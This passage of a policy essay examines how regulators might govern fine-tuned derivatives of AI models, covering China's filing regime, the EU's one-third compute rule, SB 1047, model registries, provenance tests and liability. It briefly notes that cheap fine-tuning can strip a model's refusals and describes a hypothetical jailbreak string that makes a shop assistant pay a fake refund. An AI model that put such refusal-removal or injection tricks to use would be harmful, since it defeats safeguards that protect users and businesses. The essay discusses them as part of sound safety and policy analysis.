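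Registrations rose after the campaign began, from 49 in March and April to 224 in September and October. Fear of enforcement and the new app store checks may have prompted makers who had avoided registering to do so. But AI applications also became easier to build over the same months, and local offices publish registrations in batches (Beijing announced 106 at once in November), so enforcement may not explain the whole increase.

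The time and uncertainty of filing may keep some companies from ever launching. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that the city's average filing time had fallen to two months after it began giving applicants individual guidance, but they didn't give the earlier average. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) also reports that the city had 216 filed models, about 27% of the national total at the time. Two months is less than half the FDA's average of 144 days for a 510(k). It is still a long wait for a product that took a week to build, though a simple application that calls a filed model would only need to register. The officials didn't say what date they count the two months from, and their figure predates the rise in filings.

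Foreign technology makes filing harder. Yin and colleagues say the CAC is more cautious when it reviews products that depend on foreign online services, partly because those services often lack the content controls that Chinese law requires. Apple had the resources to wait and to work with Chinese partners, but a small foreign company might decide not to enter the market.

### What the tests look for

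China's system mainly screens the content that AI services generate. Article 4 of the Measures forbids content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or terrorism, spreads ethnic hatred or obscenity, or harms the nation's image. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. Of the 31 risks the standard lists, 29 are kinds of illegal or unhealthy information.

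This makes it harder to judge whether the system works. A truthful answer about a forbidden political subject may count as a failure under the Chinese test, even if a user would consider a refusal worse. Even a reviewer who applied the rules perfectly would keep some useful answers, and perhaps some useful products, from the public.

The standard covers some hazards besides content. Providers must audit their software for security flaws and check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Rules in force since 15 July 2026 also forbid providers from designing human-like companions to replace real relationships or encourage dependence, according to Merits & Tree. Yin and colleagues report that companion services need a security assessment once they pass certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, so the closer review comes only after a service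 has become popular.

Acceptable answers on a test are weak evidence of what an agent will do. A customer could trick the furniture shop's assistant into paying a €5,000 refund without the conversation containing any forbidden content. A model that writes excellent malware for a skilled attacker could also give acceptable answers to questions about politics and discrimination.

The notices give the number of completed filings but not of refusals, withdrawals or later incidents at filed services, so nobody outside the government can calculate how often reviewers reject a service or how often a filed service causes harm.

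The filing requirement applies to services offered to the public, and a downloadable model isn't a service by itself. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Merits & Tree describes as the world's largest open model by number of parameters. A company that uses K3 to offer a public chatbot in China may have to file, but someone who downloads the model, removes its refusals and runs it privately does not.

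## Does approval of a base model carry over to its derivatives?

Suppose a regulator examined an open model such as Kimi K3, with its refusals in place, and approved it. If the approval also covered everything people made from the model, one review could replace thousands. Whether approval should extend that far depends on how much a change to the model can alter the risk, and on whether a legal test can identify the changes that matter. The EU's AI Act and a vetoed Californian bill both led to such tests, which an approval regime could borrow.

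### What a change can do to risk

Williams and colleagues cite a study of cheap ways to make a finished model more capable, such as fine-tuning it or letting it use tools. Most of these techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A reviewer who approves a base model because it can't do something dangerous may therefore be wrong about its derivatives.

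Other changes weaken safeguards. A model refuses harmful requests mainly because its developer trained it to, and further training can cheaply undo that training while leaving most of the model's abilities intact.

The risk can also change while the parameters stay the same. A model that misjudges a person while summarizing meeting notes does little damage, but the same mistake can deny someone a job if an employer uses the model to rank applicants. The furniture shop's assistant could promise a refund but not pay one until the shop connected it to the order database. Testing the base model alone would not reveal either hazard.

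### How harmless training affects safety

Developers can weaken a base model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it, even on data that contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe this as a known effect, though they think most well-meaning developers are unaware of it. They also found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up led to surprisingly different safety scores, so a gatekeeper who sees one score for a derivative can't tell how much of it is due to chance.

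Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers hundreds of models from three families, fine-tuned on harmless data with similar content in nine languages. After small internal changes, Llama models became more likely to comply with requests, while a Gemma model and a Qwen model became less likely. Results also depended on the training and test languages. In one example, an attack failed against all three versions trained and tested in English but succeeded all three times with another combination of languages.

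These shifts in safety were largely independent of changes in general ability, so a maker who tests a derivative on ordinary benchmarks learns little about whether it still refuses harmful requests. Buyers may know even less. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which examines fine-tuned versions of two small open models, notes that organizations must decide whether to deploy, block or patch such a model without full details of how its maker trained it.

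### Why one tested version may not represent the next

A gatekeeper could try to save work by approving a recipe, meaning a base model, training data and settings together, and letting the maker rerun it freely. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) tested how consistent the results would be. The study combined nine models with four amounts of data to make 36 recipes, and ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs. Each run trained a model to detect made-up answers. Runs of the same recipe differed only in the random seed, a number that determines, for example, which training examples a run uses and in what order.

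Choi and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the model's accuracy was below 70%, where guessing would give 50%. One recipe averaged 88.4% accuracy but failed in 12 of its 59 runs. Most of its models scored about 97%, while several did little better than guessing. Of the 27 recipes whose average was above 70%, 15 failed in more than 10% of their runs.

Suppose a company gets approval for one good model from the recipe that failed in 12 of 59 runs, and then reruns the recipe every month. The chance that all 12 new models work is (47/59)¹² ≈ 0.07, so the chance of at least one failure within a year is about 93%. The company could test each new model before release, as the FDA's predetermined change control plans require, but then the approval depends on those tests rather than on the first model's score.

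Showing that a recipe is reliable takes many runs. If a recipe fails with probability *ε*, the chance of *N* runs without a failure is (1 − *ε*)ᴺ. To be 90% confident that it fails at most 10% of the time, a maker needs 0.9ᴺ ≤ 0.1, which means 22 runs without a failure. To be 99% confident that it fails at most 1% of the time, the maker needs 459. A maker might be able to afford that many runs for a small model but not for a large one. Choi and colleagues checked the model cards of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face and found that none gave a failure rate and only three gave results from more than one run.

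A training recipe that works reliably on one kind of data may also fail on another. One recipe never failed in 59 runs on questions and answers but failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue. A hospital that uses a published recipe to train a model on its own patients' records therefore can't rely on the publisher's results.

Longer training in smaller steps, along with other changes, cut one model's failure rate from 21% to 2%. These experiments measured accuracy on a narrow task, not safety, but Fraser and colleagues' unstable safety scores suggest that safety may vary between runs too.

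### The EU's one-third rule

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) judges modified models mainly by how much computing the modification used, which is easier to measure than safety. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original, measured in operations such as additions and multiplications.

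If a base model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is one-third of that, or 10²⁴. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10²⁰ operations falls below the threshold by a factor of 10,000.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses fixed thresholds instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, a category that normally starts at 10²⁵, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. In the example, the threshold would fall 30-fold, from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²². A company that fine-tuned the model with 10²³ operations would become a provider if the original developer had kept its figure secret, but not if it had published the figure. The small fine-tune is far below both thresholds.

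Anyone who modifies another developer's model enough to become the provider of a new one usually takes on light duties. They have to document only their own changes, and their copyright policy and summary of training data cover only the data they added. If the original model has systemic risk, they must also notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the systemic risks. Changes by the original developer don't create a new model. The Commission treats everything from the start of the main training run onward as the life of one model, and the developer's duties continue throughout.

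The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for modifiers of large models. It accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today and expects more to later. Its *General FAQ* calls the cases in which a modifier becomes a provider "exceptional circumstances". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers.

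The rule's weakness is that it measures the computing power used to change a model rather than the effect of the change. A technique that uses 1% of the original training compute falls short of the rule's threshold by a factor of 33, even if it improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) notes that the Act's threshold for systemic risk also counts only training compute, although developers now improve results by having models reason for longer before they answer. Caputo adds that these provisions cover "models", although the systems and agents that people build from them may be a growing source of risk.

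### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Testers needn't repeat tests of anything the change leaves unaffected. If someone other than the original provider made the change, they become the provider. The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect.

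Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through several cases for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In one, a retailer buys software that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then adds performance reviews, so that the software can assess current staff for promotion, and a feature that analyzes applicants' videos. These changes are probably a substantial modification. Regular retraining on recent applications is a less clear case, since it might shift accuracy between demographic groups. Lowering the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page is also borderline, although it changes no code.

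This rule can apply to agent configurations. Schnurr lists new tools, scaffolding and revised instructions, as well as fine-tuning, among the changes that may affect compliance. Under a parallel provision, a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change any parameters.

Scholars disagree about how far that provision reaches. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that an employer becomes a provider by running just a few applicants through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if a person checks the results. Schnurr is less sure about employees who use a general assistant to summarize résumés but rank the applicants themselves. An agent with access to a company's records might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned. The provision fits that case badly because it assumes somebody chose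 the purpose.

The rule can also miss risks that arise when systems interact. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's surgical risk and another, from a different maker, uses the estimate to set its alarm thresholds after the operation. An update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The first maker declared the update in advance, so the update needs no new assessment. But the second maker tested its alarms with the old estimates, so the alarms may now work less well even though nobody has modified them.

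In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until the guidelines clarify the borderline cases, a provider has a reason to describe future changes broadly in its first assessment.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have made the original developer responsible for many derivatives. It would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would not have needed a state agency's approval. At first the bill would have covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

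Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from doing so. Derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned or combined with other software. Someone who modified a covered model would have become the developer of a new one only by fine-tuning it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Developers would also have needed a way to shut down the copies and derivatives they controlled, but no others.

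Critics objected that the developer of an open model can't control what strangers do with it. The bill required only reasonable care, but a cautious company might still have decided not to publish its model. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he argued instead that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

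### Three cases

The table applies each rule to a small fine-tune that removes refusals, a large harmless fine-tune that teaches a model Portuguese, and the furniture shop's decision to raise its assistant's refund limit to €5,000. The small fine-tune uses 10²⁰ operations, and the large one uses half as many as the original training. For the EU rules, the table assumes a base model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. SB 1047 wouldn't have covered a model that small, so its row assumes one that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and cost $200 million.

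| Rule | Small fine-tune that removes refusals | Large harmless fine-tune | Agent configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | Not a new model | New model, with duties for the modifier | Not a new model |
| AI Act rule on high-risk systems | Applies only in a high-risk use | Applies only in a high-risk use, if compliance or purpose changes | Doesn't apply, since handling refunds is unlikely to be high-risk |
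| SB 1047 | Derivative, so the original developer stays responsible | New covered model, so the modifier becomes responsible | Derivative, but the possible harm is far too small |

The one-third rule puts duties on the harmless fine-tune and none on the one that removes refusals. Hacker and Holweg warn that someone could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech without becoming a provider, and nobody would then have to assess the resulting chatbot. The high-risk rule is rightly based on the effect of the change, but it doesn't cover a criminal who uses a model to write malicious software, because the criminal isn't offering a high-risk system. SB 1047 would have kept a developer responsible for the model without refusals, but that developer couldn't have recalled the copies if the base model was open.

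Exempting the shop is sensible, but the one-third rule would also exempt an agent that can move money between a bank's accounts, because connecting the agent to them involves no training.

### Who should test the derivatives?

Williams and colleagues would put most duties on original developers, who are fewer and generally have more money and staff. These developers would have to consider how others might modify their models and add safeguards where feasible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check who its customers are, restrict what they fine-tune and watch for misuse. Everyone else would get voluntary guidance, while governments tracked harm from modified models.

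If enough harm occurred anyway, Williams and colleagues would support regulating a small group of modifiers directly. These are people who knowingly made significant changes to a regulated model's safeguards, or who had other reasons to expect an unacceptable risk. They would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable.

One duty they suggest for original developers, testing with a safety margin, shows when approval could reasonably carry over. Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it scores 70 on a test of some hazardous skill. If the base model scores 40 and the developer's best attempts to improve it with fine-tuning and tools reach 55, the approval could extend to ordinary derivatives, but not if the base model already scores 65. The margin would help approval carry over, somewhat as shielding does for a certified radio module. For an open model, the test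 should assume that somebody will remove the refusals. The developer would also have to repeat the test periodically, because people keep finding better ways to improve finished models.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of these duties are impractical for open models, and that a regulator with no power over modifiers couldn't step in when one made a model dangerous. Developers might also respond by banning useful modifications or monitoring their customers too closely. But a government that waits for clear proof of harm before regulating modifiers may act long after the harm has begun. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause. A rule for people who knowingly alter safeguards would also miss most of those who weaken them by accident.

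Hacker, a legal scholar, and Holweg, a professor of operations management, would give modifiers duties sooner. They would keep the one-third line but add a "consequence scan", in which the modifier works out what could go wrong because of the change. The scan borrows from an engineering method for ranking possible failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A modifier that finds a major new risk would become a provider, however little computing it used.

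Under this test, the small fine-tune that removes refusals would probably count as a new model. The large harmless fine-tune would too, unless its maker had extensive evidence that the risk was unchanged. The furniture shop's assistant wouldn't count, but a custom chatbot that posed as a doctor without safeguards might.

Hacker and Holweg would also divide the testing between the two companies. The original developer would test the base model under general conditions and keep an unmodified copy, and the modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If the modified version gave a harmful answer, the companies could put the same question to the unmodified copy. A good answer would suggest that the modification caused the problem. Small firms would have simpler duties, though they could still be liable for harm.

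This arrangement would take little of a regulator's time, because modifiers would do the scans themselves. But a criminal could skip the scan, a careless company could report that it had found nothing, and an honest modifier could miss problems. Hacker and Holweg say that fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns, but they accept that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behavior unexpectedly. Fraser and colleagues' work suggests that a model that no longer refuses harmful requests could pass a scan that looks mainly at the training data. Testing the finished model would be more likely to reveal this, if the modifier repeats the test for each new version.

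## Could registering models replace approving them?

Testing every derivative takes work that many makers won't do and no regulator could check. Registration would require much less, since a maker could release its model as soon as it had made an entry. The entry wouldn't prove the model was safe, but if someone later found a serious flaw, officials could look up whose products might share it.

### What an entry would hold

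The table lists seven fields that would make a registry of derivatives useful. The example is the assistant that the software company sells to the furniture shop.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The software company | Identifies who is legally responsible |
| Base model | Name and version of the open model | Links the product to flaws it may have inherited |
| Changes made | Fine-tuned on old support conversations | Indicates which safeguards may have weakened |
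| Tests | Refused 97 of 100 harmful requests | Allows comparison between versions |
| Uses | Answering customers, paying refunds | Indicates who could be harmed, and how badly |
| Contact | An email address that someone reads | Gives officials somewhere to send warnings |
| Incident history | Accepted forged receipts in March, fixed in two days | Reveals repeated faults |

The shop may not know which base model its assistant uses. If the shop also had to register, its entry would name the software company's assistant as the parent, and officials would trace the base model from there.

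### From a flaw to a warning

Suppose a security researcher finds a string of characters that makes a base model ignore its instructions. A customer who pasted it into a chat could get the furniture shop's assistant to refund €50 for an order that never existed. The researcher tells the registry's operator, who asks the model's developer to confirm the flaw.

The operator then searches for every entry that names the model as its parent, then for entries that name those models, and so on until it finds no more. In the earlier example, with 49 altered versions and 1,000 businesses using each of the 50 models, the operator would email up to 49 makers and 50,000 businesses. These warnings should go out privately before any public notice, because a public notice would also teach thieves the trick.

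Each maker checks whether its version still has the flaw, since later training may have removed it. A maker that finds the flaw can retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw the product. It then records what it did. Without a registry, the developer of an open model could publish a warning but would usually have no list of the people who need it.

The search for a model's descendants stops wherever a maker has not named the parent model. IBM's Granite 3.1 had five generations of descendants. If 90% of makers named the parent, the operator would have about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding a given fifth-generation model, because all five links would have to be recorded.

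### Who would have to register?

The best-known proposals cover only the largest models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) suggested a threshold slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would confidentially tell the government about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

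Few companies could have met that threshold in 2023. Open models have since overtaken GPT-4, so the same threshold would now cover many ordinary models and their derivatives.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out a fuller scheme, with Hadfield as one of the authors. They gave example thresholds that would have excluded every model released before 2024. A developer would register a model before public release if it met any of these conditions:

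- Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations.
- Its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- It uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time when running.
- Its training used at least 10²³ operations, and it either trained mainly on data from a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or demonstrably makes dangerous work in such a field easier.

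To limit paperwork, developers could group similar models into a family. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's most capable member by, say, 20% in size, computing, data or a dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer would only report its name. Developers would check their entries twice a year, and those that failed to comply would be fined a percentage of their turnover.

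The family rule would save a lot of work, but if it covers derivatives made by other people, it has the same weakness as the EU's one-third rule. A small fine-tune can remove a model's refusals without making the model larger or adding much to its training, so whoever made the fine-tune might report only a name.

McKernon and colleagues want to keep registration separate from licensing because they think AI safety standards are still too immature to enforce. But the two are hard to separate. Hadfield and colleagues would remove developers from the register for inadequate or deceptive disclosures. If nobody may use an unregistered model, removal amounts to a ban, and an official who decides which disclosures are inadequate has some power over which models people may use. China's filing system already works much like this for prominent services.

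### Identifiers for agents

A model registry can't identify which instance of a model is sending out fraudulent invoices. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each Boeing 747 has its own identity as well as a model name. Anyone dealing with that instance could then look up information about it. Chan thinks identifiers are most warranted where an AI system can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people.

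The furniture shop's assistant makes payments, so it would be a candidate for identifiers. If each of its 10,000 monthly questions started a new session, the shop would need 10,000 identifiers a month, and only software could issue that many.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent identifiers with the numbers an operating system gives to running programs, which let a user stop one program without switching off the computer. A company that hosts agents could likewise use identifiers to stop only the agent causing harm. But someone could steal an identifier and pass their own agent off as someone else's, and attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

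Later designs add more of the information an incident responder would want. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) describes a directory that agents use to find one another, which lists each agent's abilities, security certificates and renewal date. The directory's operator can hide entries that nobody renews, which helps with outdated records. *AICID* (2026) presents a working prototype registry for AI systems that do scientific research. Each record links a system to its base model, human operator and published work. Journals could ask for the identifier with each submitted paper, which would give researchers a practical reason to register.

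### The EU's unfinished database

The EU is building a public registry for high-risk AI systems, but most AI products will fall outside it. When the AI Act was first proposed, officials estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 71* page reproduces the law, under which providers enter their own systems in an EU database and public authorities enter the systems they use. Anyone can read most of the entries, but only certain authorities can see those in areas such as law enforcement. Safety systems for roads, power and water go into national databases instead.

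According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, a database entry includes the provider's contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and whether it is on sale or recalled. The entry has no field for the base model, changes to it or past incidents. If someone found a flaw in a base model, officials couldn't reliably use the database to find the recruiting tools built on it.

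Another part of the Act partly fills this gap. When a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system by modifying someone else's, the original provider must tell that company about known limitations and failure modes (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

The European Commission's database of high-risk AI systems isn't ready. In August 2026 its site, *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, still carried the label "POC", presumably for "proof of concept". Henning (2026) reported in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the Commission would launch the database in the second half of 2027.

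It is unclear when companies must register. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for listed high-risk uses but did not change the separate article on registration. That article has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. Yet the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database tell providers to supply a declaration of conformity, which most do not have to draw up until December 2027.

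A provider whose system has a listed use can decide that the system is exempt from high-risk status, but it must still register and give its grounds. Without this requirement, officials would have no list of the companies that had claimed the exemption. The Commission had proposed dropping the duty. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that industry largely welcomed the idea, while critics warned of a loophole. The final deal kept the duty, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

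### Checking who a model's parents are

A registry needs a way to check the parent models that makers name and to find any they omit. If a model is open, a tester can compare its parameters with those of possible parents. Fine-tuning changes most parameters only slightly, whereas models trained separately have unrelated parameters.

*modelDNA* does this by sampling the same positions in both models. It gave a quantized copy of one Mistral model a similarity of 0.998 to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. A scan takes about two minutes and reads at most 300 megabytes of a model that might fill 15 gigabytes. In a trial on 15 real models, it found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and made no false matches in 107 other comparisons. The trial was small, so by the statistical rule used earlier for chatbot tests, the true rate of false matches could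 still be nearly 3%.

Other methods that look inside models have done equally well. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) correctly identified every related pair among 21 open models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compared models by how they refuse harmful requests and named the right family for all 76 derivatives it tested. But it always picked the closest of six families, so it would have misidentified a model from any other family.

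If a company keeps its model on its own computers, a tester can examine only the model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models the same random prompts and compared the next word or word fragment each produced. They counted a model as a derivative if it agreed with the suspected parent significantly more often than with unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the test identified 80% to 90% of true derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct.

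*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a model is related to a parent model by using multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently gets wrong in an unusual way. A teacher who saw two pupils make the same strange mistakes might similarly suspect copying. In one illustration, a related model gave the parent's answer to 39 of 40 such questions, and an unrelated model did so for 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method identified 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly matched 1% of unrelated ones.

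Even a 1% false-positive rate causes trouble when most models are unrelated. Suppose officials test 100,000 models with no stated parent, and 1,000 of them descend from the flawed base model. Stemma would detect about 878 of those and wrongly flag 1% of the other 99,000, or 990, so more than half of the flagged models would be unrelated to the base model. That is accurate enough for sending warning emails, since the worst result is a needless check, but officials would need stronger evidence, such as a comparison of parameters, to impose a fine or force a withdrawal.

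*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests whose error rates a tester can calculate exactly. But the tests are costly to run and require the original developer's training data, which many companies won't share.

Comparing parameters can't reveal all of a model's ancestry. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers without copying any of its parameters. Alpaca, for example, learned from text that an OpenAI model had written, but its parameters would match only those of Meta's model. A developer could also deliberately disguise a model's ancestry, and Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that the developer isn't trying to evade the test.

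### The cost of a million entries

If each entry took ten minutes, registering a million derivatives would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for about 100 people. At €40 an hour, this would cost about €6.7 million, or less than €7 per model. Reviewing the same million models for 40 hours each would take 240 times as long.

Ten minutes is enough only if the maker already knows the answers. Running the safety tests could take much longer than typing in their results. If makers also spent ten minutes on each of the two yearly checks that McKernon and colleagues recommend, registration would take 500,000 hours in the first year. Since most published models have hardly any users, many makers would probably not bother to update their entries, which would go out of date.

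Hosting platforms could do much of this automatically. When someone uploads a model, Hugging Face already has the account name, the date and the files. It could create the entry and check the stated parent with a scan like modelDNA's. At two minutes per scan, checking 2,500 new models a day would take 83 hours of computing, which four ordinary computers could handle. The scan would also identify many of the missing parents, although modelDNA's library contains only 37 base models so far.

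A platform can't fill in every registration field because it doesn't know how a hospital or a shop will use the model. It also never sees most agent configurations. A company that runs models for its customers could register those configurations automatically, but nobody could do that for a shop that runs an open model on its own computer.

### Missing makers and ignored warnings

Hadfield and colleagues expect that nearly everyone who registers will mean no harm. They argue that registration would still help the police, because refusing to register would mark a developer out for scrutiny. This is plausible when a dozen large companies have to register. If a million derivatives had to be registered and 20% were not, the police would have 200,000 models to look into, nearly all from people who had forgotten to register or had never heard of the rule.

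Anonymous publishers are easier to warn than to penalize. An email to an account can reach a volunteer whose name nobody knows, but a court can't fine someone it can't identify. The EU requires providers to prove their identity before they register. That is reasonable for a company selling recruiting software, but a hobbyist might publish on a foreign site instead. McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries recognize one another's registrations, which would save honest developers work but wouldn't cover copies in countries that don't take part.

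Like light review, registration can replace approval only where the first few accidents do little damage and somebody can fix the product afterwards. Registration therefore suits the furniture shop's assistant, but not a model that a criminal uses to write malicious software, because the criminal would not register it or act on a warning.

Even honest owners may ignore a warning. If one in ten of the 50,000 businesses in the example did nothing, the operator would have 5,000 to pursue. Spending half an hour on each would take 2,500 hours. An operator with no power to order a fix could only write to them again. Officials also have to act on the reports they receive, and the FDA was slow to act on those about prolapse mesh.

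## Can liability control the makers of derivative models?

A maker that ignores a registry's warning may still have to pay if its product hurts someone. Liability is the legal duty to compensate people for harm, and the prospect of paying gives makers a reason to be careful even if no official checks their products. If a million derivatives go on sale and 50 of them injure people, the courts have to handle claims over only those 50, while an approval regime would have to review all million.

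### When lawsuits work better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that four things determine whether lawsuits or regulation control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the maker could pay for the harm, how likely victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run. The table applies them to three kinds of AI maker.

| | Large developer of a base model | Small company that fine-tunes | Anonymous publisher |
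|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Knows the model well, but not every use of it | Knows its customers, but may not know that fine-tuning has weakened refusals | May know little, or may have removed the refusals on purpose |
| Ability to pay | High, except after a catastrophe | Often low | Unknown |
| Chance of a lawsuit | High for obvious injuries | Lower, since victims may not know who altered the model | Close to zero |
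| Administrative cost | Few companies, so regulation is affordable | Many products, so lawsuits are cheaper than reviews | High either way, because someone must first find the publisher |

Many small fine-tuners are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. This weakens liability, even though lawsuits look like the cheapest way to control these companies. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how having too few assets affects behavior. Suppose a €5,000 safety test would cut the yearly chance that a fine-tuned model causes a €2 million injury from 2% to 1%. The test prevents €20,000 of harm on average, so the company ought to run it. But a company with €50,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so the test saves it only €500 on average. The test would pay for itself only if the company had at least €500,000.

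The problem is milder if courts excuse makers that took reasonable care. A company that ran the test would then owe nothing after an accident, so the test would remove its 2% chance of having to pay. But a company would still need €250,000, five times what this one has, for the test to be worthwhile.

*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes makers that can't pay from makers that nobody can find. If victims identify only one in ten careless makers, a court could restore the deterrent by multiplying damages by ten, provided those makers can pay. Higher damages add no deterrent for a company that a single injury would already bankrupt, or for a publisher that nobody ever identifies.

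Regulation has a different weakness, because regulators know less about each product than its maker does. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. A legal minimum can restrain makers that couldn't pay damages, while the threat of a lawsuit pushes richer makers to do more than the minimum.

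### Approval can block a lawsuit

Combining pre-market approval with liability is harder if approval protects a maker from being sued. US law bars states from adding to federal safety requirements for medical devices, and a court judgment against a maker can count as an added requirement.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a failed pacemaker wire, and the maker argued that FDA clearance protected it. The Supreme Court disagreed, largely because clearance establishes only that a device is equivalent to an older one. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst during a heart procedure. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest pathway, and the Court held that this barred most claims under state law. Patients can still sue a maker that broke the FDA's requirements.

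If a similar rule applied to AI and a regulator missed a flaw in a base model, victims might be unable to sue the developer. They would then have to claim against a fine-tuner who has only €50,000.

There is a case for giving approved products some protection from lawsuits. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* argues that courts make mistakes, and that this uncertainty discourages companies from offering useful products. Compliance with a safety standard should therefore sometimes block lawsuits and sometimes only reduce the penalty. The argument is more convincing for a PMA review, which takes well over a thousand staff hours, than for a short automated test of a derivative. Legislators could limit the protection to the exact version and hazards the reviewer examined, so it wouldn't cover later fine-tuning.

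### What happened when devices left review

The best evidence on whether lawsuits can replace review comes from medical devices. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device to a less strictly regulated class. Between 1988 and 2015, the agency moved 12 types from class III to class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses and digital mammography machines. In 1996 and 1998, it moved many others, such as ventilator tubing, from class II to class I, and their makers no longer needed clearance.

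Rogers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in each reclassified type with the change over the same years in similar types that had not been reclassified. If injuries rose by three a year in the reclassified type and by two in the comparison group, the estimated effect of reclassification is one more injury a year. In the "stacked" version Rogers used, each reclassification has its own comparison group, so a type that has already been reclassified never serves as the baseline for a later one. Rogers tried three comparison groups: types with similar past figures, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA reclassified only later. Before reclassification, trends in the reclassified types and the comparison groups were similar.

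The table gives the results for Rogers's preferred groups, which had similar past figures.

| | Class III to class II | Class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up about 140% | Up about 60%, but not statistically significant |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | Up about 315% | No data, since most makers no longer submit |
| New firms | Up about 600%, by FDA submissions | Up 72%, by patents |
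| Price of procedures using the devices | Little change | Down about 27% |
| Serious adverse events | No significant rise overall | Down |

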